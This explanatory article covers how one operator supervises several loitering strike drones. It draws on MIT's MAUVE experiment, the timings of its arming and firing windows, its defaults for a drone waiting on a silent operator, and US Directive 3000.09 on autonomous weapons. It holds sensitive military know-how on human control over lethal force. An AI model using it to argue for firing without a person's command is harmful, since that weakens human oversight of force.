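# Supervising several strike drones that loiter until a person acts

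## What does a person supervising several strike drones do?

A semi-autonomous strike drone is an armed, uncrewed aircraft that flies and navigates itself but attacks only targets a person has selected. Since nobody has to steer it, one operator can in principle look after several at once, watching them all, changing the plan when something unforeseen happens, and giving the commands to arm and fire. Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automated machines, monitors them and steps in from time to time.

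Supervisory control is older than the armed drone. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did much of the early work on it with remote machines for use under the sea and in space. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, he compares it to the relationship between a boss and a subordinate. The person gives the machine goals, limits and plans. The machine does the job with its own sensors, reports progress and difficulties, and sends raw sensor data on request. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, emphasized the intermediary computer, which they likened to a knowledgeable member of staff. It senses, acts and corrects on its own, while the person sets the starting conditions and adjusts them occasionally.

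In Sheridan's account, the supervisor's job has five parts, which usually run in a cycle. The supervisor plans a task, teaches the computer the plan by entering it, monitors the computer for errors and failures, intervenes when the plan runs out or the computer needs help, and learns from the experience. With strike drones, planning means deciding which aircraft visits which target and when, and teaching means entering those routes. Monitoring goes on throughout the mission. Intervening ranges from dragging a route clear of a new missile site to pressing the fire button. The supervisor may learn something as simple as not sending two drones to fire in the same minute.

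One person can supervise more than one machine because monitoring does not demand constant attention. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) compare the work to air traffic control, where one controller handles many aircraft because the pilots do the flying.

### Why militaries want one operator for many drones

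In the 2000s, several people served one aircraft, and the US military wanted to invert that ratio. Mitchell and colleagues reported that the Predator, the best-known American armed drone of the time, had a crew of three and a support staff many times larger. Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) counted a crew of two in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*.

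In RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary for the British defence think tank, Richard Drake writes that an older type of drone can require 150 to 200 people, including maintenance, piloting and targeting crews, and that even Ukraine's cheap drones mostly need at least one operator each. Training an operator for a traditional remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks, which is manageable until a force needs thousands of operators. Each extra drone also adds another video feed and more decisions. Drake expects that having one person supervise several drones would ease all these demands and let small teams work from protected positions with fewer radio signals that could reveal their location, but the commentary does not test this.

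Planned US purchases give the argument some support. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) put them at more than 340,000 one-way attack drones by January 2028 and asked who would fly them. Part of the Pentagon's answer is a $100 million prize for software that lets a person command whole groups of drones by voice or text (NextGen Defense, 2026). Another Pentagon project, Swarm Forge, has two requirements that are in tension. Firms were to fly at least four drones at once with "minimal operator intervention" but under "meaningful human command", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026).

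Whether one person can manage several drones depends on which jobs the automation takes over. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe three control loops, one inside another. The innermost keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle one handles navigation, which means holding the route, getting the drone to its target on time and keeping it out of dangerous areas. The outermost manages the mission and the payload, which calls for judgement and experience. A further, looser loop checks that the aircraft is working properly, and a busy operator gets to it last.

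The outer loops depend on the inner ones, since a drone must stay in the air to reach a target on time. An operator flying by hand must therefore attend to flight first, which leaves little attention for the mission. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues link numerous Predator crashes to operators who lost track of those priorities. They argue that one person can command several drones only if automation handles flight and routine navigation while the person keeps the mission loop.

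### A strike from start to finish

An air strike follows a timetable set by an air tasking order, which schedules an attack over hours or days. The order lists which aircraft go on which strikes, when they must hit each target, which waypoints they fly through and what call signs they use. These orders are long and hard to read under pressure, and an operator has to keep comparing them with what the drones are doing.

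The operator works from a nearly fixed order that lists the targets, the time for each, and whether commanders want a damage check afterwards. The operator may ask for a later time but cannot impose one. To meet the timetable, the operator decides which drone goes to which target, in what sequence and by what route.

The clearest account of a single attack comes from MAUVE, a simulation that Mitchell and colleagues built at MIT. In it, the drone flies to its target along a planned route, turning at waypoints. If all goes well, it arrives early and loiters, circling over the target until the operator gives a command.

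The arming window comes next. It is a short period in which the operator normally makes the weapon ready, and the arm button works only if the drone is directly over the target. The firing window, also called the time-on-target window, follows immediately, and the operator must release the weapon before it closes. An operator who is late can still arm the weapon during the firing window but cannot fire it during the arming window. Neither the arm button nor the fire button works if too little time remains to finish the action. MAUVE's designers called these conditions its rules of engagement, which in real operations are orders on when force may be used and against what.

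After firing, the drone assesses the damage if the operator scheduled this before the arming window opened. Only high-priority targets require an assessment by default. The assessment takes 45 seconds in the simulation and needs no further input. The drone then leaves for its next target by itself.

Normally, the operator acts twice per target, once to arm the drone and once to fire, and everything else is automated. A drone that arrives after a window has opened does not loiter.

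### How much the computer decides

Researchers usually describe this division of labour with a ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lays out all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few |
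| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves (management by consent) |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time (management by exception) |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own programming calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

Levels 5 and 6 matter most for weapons. They can produce the same result when the operator has time to respond. But if the operator is busy with another drone and does nothing, the aircraft releases a weapon under level 6 (management by exception) and not under level 5 (management by consent).

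A weakness of the scale is that it combines several functions into one number. A designer can automate showing information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out, each without the others. A drone that navigates entirely by itself but fires only on command is near the top of the scale for navigation and near the bottom for firing, so a level means little unless the task is specified.

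### The MAUVE experiment

In the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment (MAUVE), participants supervised four identical drones sent to suppress enemy air defences by destroying the sites that threaten other aircraft. One screen held a map and the command buttons. A second showed the schedule, the state of each drone and two message windows, one for people and one for the drones. Mitchell and colleagues described the experiment in a 2005 report for Boeing's Phantom Works, and *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) gives a shorter account in a journal.

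Each session lasted 30 minutes and contained 19 targets: six high priority, seven medium and six low. An operator who armed and fired at all of them by hand would give 38 commands, or one about every 47 seconds, on top of dealing with anything unexpected. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time, to fit a strike that would last hours into half an hour, so it tested how operators handle a heavy workload more than how they handle boredom.

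The drones took off with a plan that would get each of them to its targets 30 seconds before each arming window if nothing went wrong. The experimenters then introduced re-planning events, which required the operator to change what a drone was going to do. A new target or threat area might appear, or an old threat might vanish. Commanders might reassign a target to a different drone, or add or cancel a damage check. A drone might develop a fault and have to return home. The quieter session had seven such events, one at a time and roughly three minutes apart. The busier one had 13, some in clusters of two or three within a minute.

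The instructions ranked the operator's objectives, because they were bound to conflict:

1. Get every drone back to base within the time limit.
2. Comply with changes to the mission.
3. Destroy each target before its firing window closes.
4. Assess the damage wherever the order requires it.
5. Keep the drones away from threats.
6. Answer questions from commanders.

An order to leave a target alone therefore took priority over the instruction to destroy it. Answering questions was deliberately made the lowest priority, so that the delay before an answer would measure how much attention the operator had to spare. Each session included twelve questions, about two minutes apart, such as how many targets were coming up in the next five minutes.

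Each participant got one of four levels of help, which Cummings and Mitchell call decision support. The lowest level, "manual", showed the schedule as a table of text and times. The "passive" level showed the same information as a coloured timeline for each drone, covering the next 15 minutes. At the "active" level, the software also looked for times when several drones would need the operator at once and recommended postponing one of the targets. At these three levels, the operator armed and fired by hand. At the fourth, "super active", the computer armed and fired by itself whenever the rules of engagement allowed, and the operator had up to 30 seconds beforehand to veto each action. The operator still handled the routes and judged whether each attack was appropriate.

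The designers matched the four to levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 of the scale, though the match is loose in places, since a timeline displays a schedule rather than a set of options. They left out levels 3 and 5 as too similar to the ones they tested. The omission of level 5 is unfortunate because that level is management by consent, in which a computer would prepare each shot and wait for a person to approve it. MAUVE instead compares people who fire by hand with people who may veto.

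Twelve people took part, ten men and two women, aged 20 to 42. Nine were serving US Air Force officers or members of an officer training programme, and nine had some experience as pilots. None had operated a military drone. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to reach a set standard before the real sessions; two needed an extra practice run. Each participant worked with one level of support, with three people at each level. Everyone did both the quiet and the busy session, and the experimenters varied the order.

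The software logged every mouse click and every change in a drone's status. The researchers used these logs and their own notes to measure how long drones waited for attention, how well operators understood the situation, and how often operators struck a target after an order to spare it. They also calculated an overall score out of 1,000, adding points for destroyed targets and completed damage checks and deducting points for wrong strikes, hits from enemy fire and late returns. The operators rated their own workload after each session.

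This design makes some comparisons much more reliable than others. The study measured the effect of a busier mission within the same twelve people, but it measured the effect of more automation by comparing one group of three with another. A single unusually strong or weak operator could therefore shift a group's average a good deal. Cummings and Mitchell caution that the small number of participants limits how far the results generalise.

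## Why make a drone loiter until a person acts?

Under the hold rule, a MAUVE drone that reaches a live target will "loiter indefinitely unless the user intervenes", as Mitchell and colleagues put it. To send the drone on without attacking, the operator has to press a button marked "Move to Next Target".

A target is live until a drone destroys it or its firing window closes. The map shows live targets in red and then turns them grey. The hold rule covers only live targets, which implies that a drone arriving at a grey one continues along its route. A drone that arrives during the firing window skips the usual wait for it to open, because the operator can arm the drone at once, but it still holds if no command comes.

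The rule depends on the target's state when the drone arrives. Nothing ends the hold afterwards, even if the window closes or commanders withdraw the target. A drone that arrives a minute before the window closes and gets no command is therefore worse off than one that arrives a second after. Both miss the target, but only the later drone flies on.

MAUVE lets operators place "loiter points" on a route, where a drone circles for a time they choose in advance and then continues by itself, but it has no such timer for a drone waiting over a target.

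### Five possible defaults

A default is what the drone does if nobody gives it a command. MAUVE's timings make it easy to compare several defaults on a single event. After a drone's planned 30-second wait, the arming window lasts 10 seconds and the firing window another 20. Suppose a drone arrives just as the operator turns to another for 60 seconds. When the operator looks back, the firing window has just closed.

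The comparison below is inferred from those timings, not from an experiment. MAUVE included only two of these defaults: holding until an operator fired by hand, and firing unless an operator vetoed it (the "super active" level).

| Default | If the target is valid and the operator is late | If nobody should hit the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hold indefinitely | The drone misses this target and keeps losing time until the operator notices | No weapon released, but the drone loses time over a target it no longer has |
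| Hold until the window closes, then move on | The drone misses this target but leaves on schedule | No weapon released, and no delay beyond the planned wait |
| Skip to the next target on arrival | The drone misses this target, even if the operator is free again within seconds | No weapon released, and almost no time lost |
| Return to base | The drone misses this target and every later one on its route | No weapon released, but the later targets go unvisited |
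| Fire unless vetoed | Nothing: the drone hits the target on time | A wrong strike, which nobody can undo |

Skipping appears to lose little in the table because the operator is away for the full minute. If the operator were away for only 45 seconds, a drone that had waited would still have 15 seconds of firing window left, perhaps enough to arm and fire, while one that had skipped would be on its way elsewhere. The drone that skipped would also reach its next target early, and would skip that one too if the operator were still busy. If the distraction lasted long enough, the drone could go through its whole list without firing.

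Returning to base is too drastic a response to an operator who hasn't responded for a minute. MAUVE's return-to-base command deletes the drone's remaining targets and waypoints and plans a straight line home, which could cross a threat area. That may suit a drone with a fault, but an operator who was just busy would find a healthy drone leaving the mission.

Firing unless vetoed gives the best result when the target is valid and by far the worst when the target is not. If the operator were away for the whole minute, they could not veto arming or firing, and the computer would go ahead with both.

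Only this last default releases a weapon when the operator does nothing. The other four keep the weapon on the aircraft and differ in where the aircraft goes. People can easily confuse the question of whether a drone should fire automatically with the question of where it should go. A good argument against automatic firing supports holding, but it supports skipping or a timed hold just as well.

### The case for holding

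The main argument is that an operator's inaction should not kill anyone. An operator may be silent because the attack is fine, because another drone needs attention, or because a message about this target is still unread. The computer cannot distinguish between these reasons. Wrongly treating silence as an instruction to wait loses a target, whereas wrongly treating it as permission to fire may kill people whom commanders had decided to spare.

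A little arithmetic shows how strong this argument is. Let *p* be the chance that nobody should hit the target, *W* the harm of a wrong strike and *M* the harm of missing a valid target. When the operator is silent, firing costs *p* × *W* on average, while not firing costs (1 − *p*) × *M*, leaving aside any time the drone then wastes. Firing is the better default only if

*W* / *M* < (1 − *p*) / *p*.

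If one target in twenty is off limits, the right-hand side is 19, so a wrong strike would have to be less than 19 times as bad as a missed target. If one in five is off limits, the figure drops to 4. These values of *p* are illustrations, but there is reason to expect *p* to be higher than average when an operator is silent, because operators are busiest when plans are changing, which is also when commanders are likely to withdraw a target.

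Mitchell and colleagues give an example of operators failing to stop an automated weapon. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The operators did not recognise that the system had locked onto aircraft instead of enemy missiles. The researchers think designers should be very careful about automating away human delay in cases like this.

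Holding also gives the operator time to check. If a drone arrives half a minute early, the operator can read the latest messages and compare the target with the order before the arm button starts working. Extra time no longer helps with that shot once the firing window closes.

Of the five defaults, holding also closes off the fewest later choices, at least while the drone can safely stay. A circling drone still has its weapon, its route and its list of targets. The operator always knows where it is and can arm it, send it on or bring it home. MAUVE also lets operators return a missed target to the schedule, and a drone still overhead would be well placed to attack it.

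### The case against holding

Fuel is the first limit on how long a drone can loiter, so any real version of the hold rule also needs a rule for when fuel runs low. Well before that point, the waiting drone is burning fuel that the plan had reserved for later targets.

Waiting near the target can also be dangerous. Because MAUVE's targets are air defences, the drones circle over or near sites that can shoot them down. Threat areas in the simulation can grow, move or appear without warning, so a spot that was safe on arrival may not stay safe. Mitchell and colleagues call waiting inefficient and potentially "extremely hazardous" for drones with set attack times and shifting threats.

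The effect on later targets is easier to quantify. Mitchell and colleagues point out that waiting does little harm while a route has slack (spare time), but a great deal once the slack is gone. A MAUVE drone has 30 spare seconds before the next target's arming window, and the arming and firing windows add another 30. A drone that leaves a target one minute behind plan therefore reaches the next one just as its firing window closes. Operators cannot order it to fly faster, so missing one command means losing both targets unless they can shorten the route, reassign the next target or get a later attack time.

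Stalled drones are also hard to spot, which makes all this worse. MAUVE colours each drone by what it is doing, and a loitering drone is orange whether its arming window has yet to open or closed three minutes ago. When the window closes, the target under the drone turns grey, but the drone itself looks the same. The operator must notice the problem before starting to fix it, and the operators most likely to have a stalled drone are those who were already too busy to give the command. Holding the drone gives them another task to do later.

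Holding works only if a command can reach the drone. A former Pentagon official, whose office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden, argues in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. A drone waiting for permission cannot receive it while jammed. Real drones have separate rules for a lost link, but an enemy who can trigger those rules can stop the attack without firing at the drone.

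### Would automatic release be better?

Most of these drawbacks come from requiring the drone to wait indefinitely. A designer could still prohibit it from firing without a command but let it leave when its time window ends.

Suppose that after the same 60-second absence, the operator needs another two minutes to notice the stalled drone. Under MAUVE's rule, the drone leaves two minutes behind plan and reaches its next target a minute after that target's window has closed. With automatic release, it leaves as soon as the first window closes and arrives with its usual 30 seconds to spare, so the operator misses one target instead of two. Automatic release doesn't make use of the weapon less safe, because neither version fires and the fire button would not have worked after the window closed.

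Automatic release has drawbacks. The drone sets off along a route that nobody has checked for a minute or more, perhaps towards a new threat area. An operator who remembers it circling one target may be confused to find it halfway to another. Its departure also removes a sign that the attack failed, because a waiting drone stays on the map where the failure happened. A commander may still want that target destroyed.

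Some fairly simple measures would deal with much of this. The drone could send a message when it leaves and keep holding if its onward route crosses a known threat. The operator could also extend the wait with one command, which would help when commanders are about to grant a later attack time. MAUVE's loiter points show that a timed departure doesn't need unusual technology.

For targets with a fixed firing window, a timed hold looks better than an indefinite one because it gives the same protection against firing by neglect and disrupts the schedule less. The argument is weaker for a target with no deadline, such as a vehicle that may emerge from a building at any time, because waiting never becomes pointless. In that case, holding until fuel or danger forces a decision makes more sense. MAUVE does not settle the matter because it did not compare both kinds of hold on the same mission.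 Such a test would be needed to learn whether operators find a drone that leaves by itself more troublesome than one that stays.

### What US policy requires

The closest policy counterpart to the hold rule is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Both address what a weapon should do when it cannot finish an attack as intended. The department first issued the directive seven years after the MAUVE experiment, so it could not have influenced MAUVE's design.

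The Department of Defense's original *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required a weapon to complete an attack in the time that commanders and operators intended. If it could not, it had to end the attack or seek further operator input before continuing. The 2023 version kept this clause but changed several details.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
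| If the weapon cannot meet them | End the attack or "seek" operator input before continuing | End the attack or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon behaves this way | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| What operators must be able to understand | A readily understandable interface with "traceable" feedback | The same, with "transparent" feedback and, for example, a clear indication of which actions fall to the operator and which to the system |
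| Lost communications | A specific clause for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No such clause |

The small change from "seek" to "obtain" is useful because a weapon that sends a request and then carries on without a reply has arguably sought input but has not obtained it. Read literally, the 2023 wording rules that out. The testing standard, however, became softer, changing from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence", which is probably more realistic for complicated software.

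MAUVE's hold rule fits the clause on unfinished attacks, because a drone whose window has closed cannot fire and waits for the operator. But a drone that moved on, skipped the target or went home when the window closed would fit equally well, because it would have ended the attack. The directive governs whether the attack continues, and the designer decides where the aircraft goes next.

MAUVE fits less well with the 2023 example about the interface, which calls for a clear indication of what the operator needs to do. A drone in MAUVE stays the same orange before and after its window, so its color is a poor indication. This is a fault in the display more than in the rule, but holding the drone indefinitely makes it more serious.

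### Firing by itself can still count as semi-autonomous

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further operator intervention.

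The distinction therefore depends on who chooses the target. Under the 2023 definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may use autonomy for tracking, guidance and even the "timing of when to fire", as long as the operator keeps control over target selection. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary likewise doesn't count loitering munitions as autonomous if they wait for a good moment to hit a target a person has already chosen. A drone that fires by itself at a target on the operator's list could thus be semi-autonomous under US policy, and on this reading MAUVE's super active drones could be too.

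The directive classes a weapon that picks its own targets as autonomous, even when a supervisor can stop it. The strike drones in MAUVE's hand-fired conditions exceed the definition of semi-autonomous, since a person both approves the target and gives the command to fire.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior defence officials before formal development and from three again before use in the field, while semi-autonomous weapons do not. The directive requires this review but does not ban autonomous weapons, although Lawfare reports a widespread misperception inside and outside the Pentagon that it does. The directive's central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs Congress, this means, among other things, that a person must determine that the weapon will be used with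 appropriate care and in line with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Someone could make that determination before the drone takes off.

The policy also does not treat holding fire as the safe choice in every case. The 2023 text requires designers to reduce unintended attacks to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", which it says does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging. Someone who wants a person to trigger every shot has to argue for it on other grounds, such as the difference in harm between attacking by mistake and failing to attack a valid target.

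The 2012 clause on lost communications barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, if its link failed, from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. It did not forbid attacks on targets the operator had selected before the link failed, so a drone that lost contact could have attacked the targets on an approved list without breaching the clause.

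The 2023 version has no equivalent clause, but its other provisions have much of the same effect. The definition still limits semi-autonomous weapons to targets selected by an operator, and the directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must plan for. Under the clause on unfinished attacks, if a drone cannot complete its attack within the intended limits and has no link for obtaining input, its only remaining option is to end the attack.

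### The 2026 review

Officials played down the 2023 revision at the time. One described it in a Department of Defense article as "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for limits on such weapons, agreed that the policy had not changed radically but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and the Pentagon to revise the directive again, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum allowed 90 days for the revision and ordered yearly reviews afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

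People close to the subject disagree about how much is at stake. Horowitz, a former official who helped write the Biden-era policy, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity" than change. Gallego (2026), a US senator, was more worried, and asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up the fielding of weapons, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. On 24 July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

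Congress may also widen the policy. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In a system like MAUVE, the directive could then cover software that decides which targets go on a drone's list, well before the drone begins to circle.

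The 90 days ran out at the start of September 2026. As of early December, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, and the latest confirmed version is the 2023 text. In any replacement, the duty to end an unfinished attack or obtain operator input would directly affect drones that wait for a command, as would the wording that lets a semi-autonomous weapon time its own shot.

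## What must the operator do after a missed firing window?

Missed windows were common in MAUVE. Mitchell and colleagues' target-by-target results imply that the average participant missed about one of the 19 targets in the quiet session and five in the busy one. Ten of the twelve participants missed the same medium-priority target in the busy session. Some of these misses happened because operators were slow and others because drones arrived late, but the results do not separate the two.

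After a missed firing window, the operator must get the drone moving again if it is still circling and work out how the delay affects the rest of its route.

### One target on the clock

Suppose a drone reaches its target at 12:00:00, with its planned 30 seconds of slack. The arming window runs from 12:00:30 to 12:00:40, and the firing window from 12:00:40 to 12:01:00. Arming and firing each take three to seven seconds, and the simulation picks each duration at random. The operator presses "Arm Payload", waits for arming to finish, and then presses "Fire Payload" early enough for firing to finish by 12:01:00.

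An operator who arms at the first opportunity has plenty of time. Arming ends by 12:00:37, and the fire button starts working at 12:00:40. If the operator presses it immediately, the task is complete by 12:00:47.

A late operator has to fit both actions into the rest of the firing window. The actions take at most 7 + 7 = 14 seconds, so the latest safe moment to begin arming is 12:00:46. A start as late as 12:00:54 can still work, because the actions can take as little as six seconds. Brzezinski and Cummings (2006) give the same range in *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control*. They count a drone as late if it arrives with too little time for the whole sequence, even if the window is still open.

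If the operator starts between 12:00:46 and 12:00:54, success depends on luck. If all durations from three to seven seconds are equally likely, a start at 12:00:48 works about seven times in eight, a start at 12:00:50 half the time, and a start at 12:00:52 one time in eight. These figures assume the operator presses the fire button as soon as arming ends. A two-second hesitation moves the latest safe start back to 12:00:44.

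The software enforces the limits with interlocks, which disable a button until its conditions are met. Both buttons work only when the drone is over the right target and there is enough time to complete that button's action before the firing window closes. The arm button works in either window, but the fire button works only during the firing window and only if the weapon is armed.

The check on the drone's position caught mistakes. Some participants saw an open window on their timeline and tried to fire, then discovered that the drone was still circling a different target whose window had already closed.

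The time limits can also protect people. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* gives the example of a drone that must drop its weapon within a very narrow window because friendly forces may be in the area at all other times. Releasing the weapon ten seconds late could then be far worse than not releasing it.

The interlocks have a gap because the time check on the arm button covers only arming. The button may still work with five seconds left, although arming and firing takes at least six. An operator can therefore arm the weapon and find that the fire button never becomes available. This is harmless in a simulation, but a real drone would have an armed weapon and no target. Mitchell and colleagues don't say whether sending the drone on disarms the weapon. A better interlock would disable arming once too little time remains to arm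 and fire.

MAUVE's windows may also be harder to meet than real ones because the simulation ran at four times real-time speed. If the windows shrank in proportion, 20 seconds would represent about 80 seconds of a real strike, but operators still read and clicked at normal human speed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the task was simpler than a real strike, so the faster pace brought the workload closer to a realistic level.

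### Getting the drone moving again

Only a completed attack triggers the drone's departure, regardless of the time, so nothing triggers it if nobody fires. A damage check scheduled by the operator won't trigger it either, because MAUVE skips the check when there has been no shot.

That is why the drone needs the "Move to Next Target" command, which takes it from waiting to leaving without the steps in between. The same command releases a drone when commanders withdraw its target.

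The operator must first recognise that the target has expired. The target turns grey on the map and in the drone's list of targets. Hovering over it shows the start and end of its window, which the operator can compare with the mission clock. The operator then selects the drone, since each drone has its own command buttons, and presses "Move to Next Target".

Brzezinski and Cummings set out the procedure in flow charts. The operator picks a drone that is loitering at a target and checks whether somebody has already destroyed the target or its window has passed. If so, the operator sends the drone on and looks for another loitering drone. When no drones are loitering, the operator turns to changes in orders, then late arrivals, routes that cross threats, and finally questions from commanders. One advantage of dealing with loitering drones first is that a single click can free one, whereas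 changing a route may take much longer.

How quickly the operator must act depends partly on the priority of the missed target. A miss normally frees 45 seconds if the target was high-priority, because the drone no longer needs to check for damage, but it usually frees no time for low- and medium-priority targets, which had no check planned.

The table shows how long the operator can take to press the button after the firing window closes. It follows from MAUVE's timings and was not part of the experiment. It assumes that the drone is scheduled to leave when the window closes, or 45 seconds later if there is a damage check, and that nobody changes the route.

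| Delay after missing a low- or medium-priority target | Delay after missing a high-priority target | What happens at the next target |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | Up to 75 seconds | The drone arrives by the time the arming window opens |
| 30 to 46 seconds | 75 to 91 seconds | The drone arrives during a window, with time for even the slowest arming and firing |
| 46 to 54 seconds | 91 to 99 seconds | The shot may or may not fit |
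| More than 54 seconds | More than 99 seconds | The drone misses this target too, unless the operator changes the plan |

A drone that arrives after the next window has closed flies straight past the grey target. This spares the operator another click, but nothing on the map stops when a second target is missed. Some overloaded participants left drones circling for several minutes, long enough to lose more than one target this way.

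### Repairing the rest of the route

Once the drone is moving, the operator compares its estimated arrival times with the windows at its later targets. All four levels of decision support show these times and windows, in a table or on a timeline. If the drone will be late for a target, the flow charts list several remedies.

The operator first checks that the drone will visit its targets in the order of their deadlines. If it won't, the operator can move a target up or down the list. MAUVE then deletes the waypoints on the affected parts of the route and joins the targets with straight lines, which may run through a threat area that the old route avoided.

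Another remedy is to shorten the route. The operator drags a waypoint to cut a corner, preferably without entering a threat area, although the charts allow a shortcut through one. This fits both the participants' instructions, which ranked destroying targets above avoiding threats, and the scoring. An enemy site fired every ten seconds at a drone inside its area, and each hit deducted 10 points, while a destroyed target earned between 22.5 and 67.5 points before the researchers converted the total to a score out of 1,000. One or two hits could therefore be worth taking to destroy an important target.

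If the drone will still be late, the operator can ask commanders for a later window, provided the drone won't be extremely late and the deadline isn't very close. Otherwise, the operator can give the target to a nearby drone or drop it. A target can belong to only one drone at a time, so reassigning it means removing it from one route and adding it to another. This gives the second drone an extra stop, so the operator has to check its arrival times too.

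The charts leave out one useful remedy, which is that an operator can cancel the damage check at an upcoming high-priority target if its arming window has not opened. The drone then reaches the following target 45 seconds sooner. Since the instructions ranked destroying targets above checking the damage, this would often be worthwhile for a drone about 45 seconds behind.

Returning to base makes sense if the drone cannot reach any of its remaining targets in time, or if the mission is nearly over. The instructions made getting every drone home on time the operator's highest priority, but the scoring didn't quite match that ranking. The operator lost one point for each second a drone was late, so an operator who destroyed a 60-point target and brought the drone home 30 seconds late would have scored higher than one who followed the instructions and brought it home on time.

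MAUVE also lets the operator add a missed target back to a route. Mitchell and colleagues do not explain how such a target would get a new window, and without a new window the drone would fly past the target.

### Asking for a later window

The "Request TOT Delay" button asks a simulated commander to move a target's window back. An operator might use it when a drone will be late or when several drones will need attention at once. The operator must make the request before the deadline, and the chance of approval falls to zero as the deadline approaches, so the button cannot reopen a window that has already closed.

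The probability of approval, *P*, depends only on *t*, the number of seconds left before the deadline when the operator asks:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/450)

| Time before the deadline | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6% |
| 120 seconds (2 minutes) | 23% |
| 300 seconds (5 minutes) | 49% |
| 900 seconds (15 minutes) | 86% |

Mitchell and colleagues describe the chance that a request made 15 minutes ahead succeeds as nearly 1.0, but their formula gives about 0.86, so roughly one request in seven would fail. For a 95% chance, the operator would have to ask more than 22 minutes ahead, but the session lasted 30 minutes and the timeline showed only the next 15.

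Participants never saw the formula. Mitchell and colleagues write that participants learned in training only that earlier requests had a better chance. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee write in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management* that participants also learned the chances at the two extremes, which were zero when the deadline was imminent and nearly 1.0 at 15 minutes. On either account, they had to guess the odds in between.

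Each answer takes five seconds, and the operator can't make another request for any target during that time. A refusal sets off an alert and puts a pop-up box over the map. The operator may then ask again, as often as they like. An approval delays the window by 30 seconds, or by more if needed to keep it clear of other targets' windows. The delay is sometimes a minute or longer, and the operator learns its length only after the commander has granted it.

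### How one delay upsets the next target

For example, a drone's first firing window closes at 12:01:00. The drone then flies for three minutes and reaches its second target at 12:04:00, where the window closes at 12:05:00. If the commander delays the first target, the drone leaves when the new window closes.

With a 30-second delay, the drone reaches the second target at 12:04:30, as the arming window opens. It has no slack left, but the operator still has time for a normal shot. A 45-second delay leaves 15 seconds of the second firing window, one second more than the slowest arming and firing need. With a 60-second delay, the drone arrives as the window closes, so the operator loses the second shot to keep the first, unless the operator delays the second too, which may put the third at risk.

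MAUVE keeps a moved window from overlapping another window on the same drone's schedule, but it doesn't guarantee that the drone can fly between the two targets in time. Cummings and Brzezinski (2010), in *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management*, write that the instructions warned operators that a granted delay could cause late arrivals later on or make several drones need attention at once.

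A delay disrupts the schedule least at the last target on a route, because only the return to base follows. The disruption is greatest on tightly packed routes, where a drone is also most likely to be late and the operator is most likely to request a delay.

### How people misused the request

Participants made between 1 and 41 requests per session, and 11.5 on average. Cummings and Mitchell's results show how the averages varied with the level of decision support:

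| Decision support | Quiet session | Busy session |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (table of times) | 1 | 5 |
| Passive (timeline) | 10 | 16 |
| Active (timeline with recommendations) | 10 | 27 |
| Super active (automatic arming and firing) | 10 | 12 |

The active group's 27 requests in the busy session would have required two and a quarter minutes of waiting for answers, plus the time spent choosing what to request.

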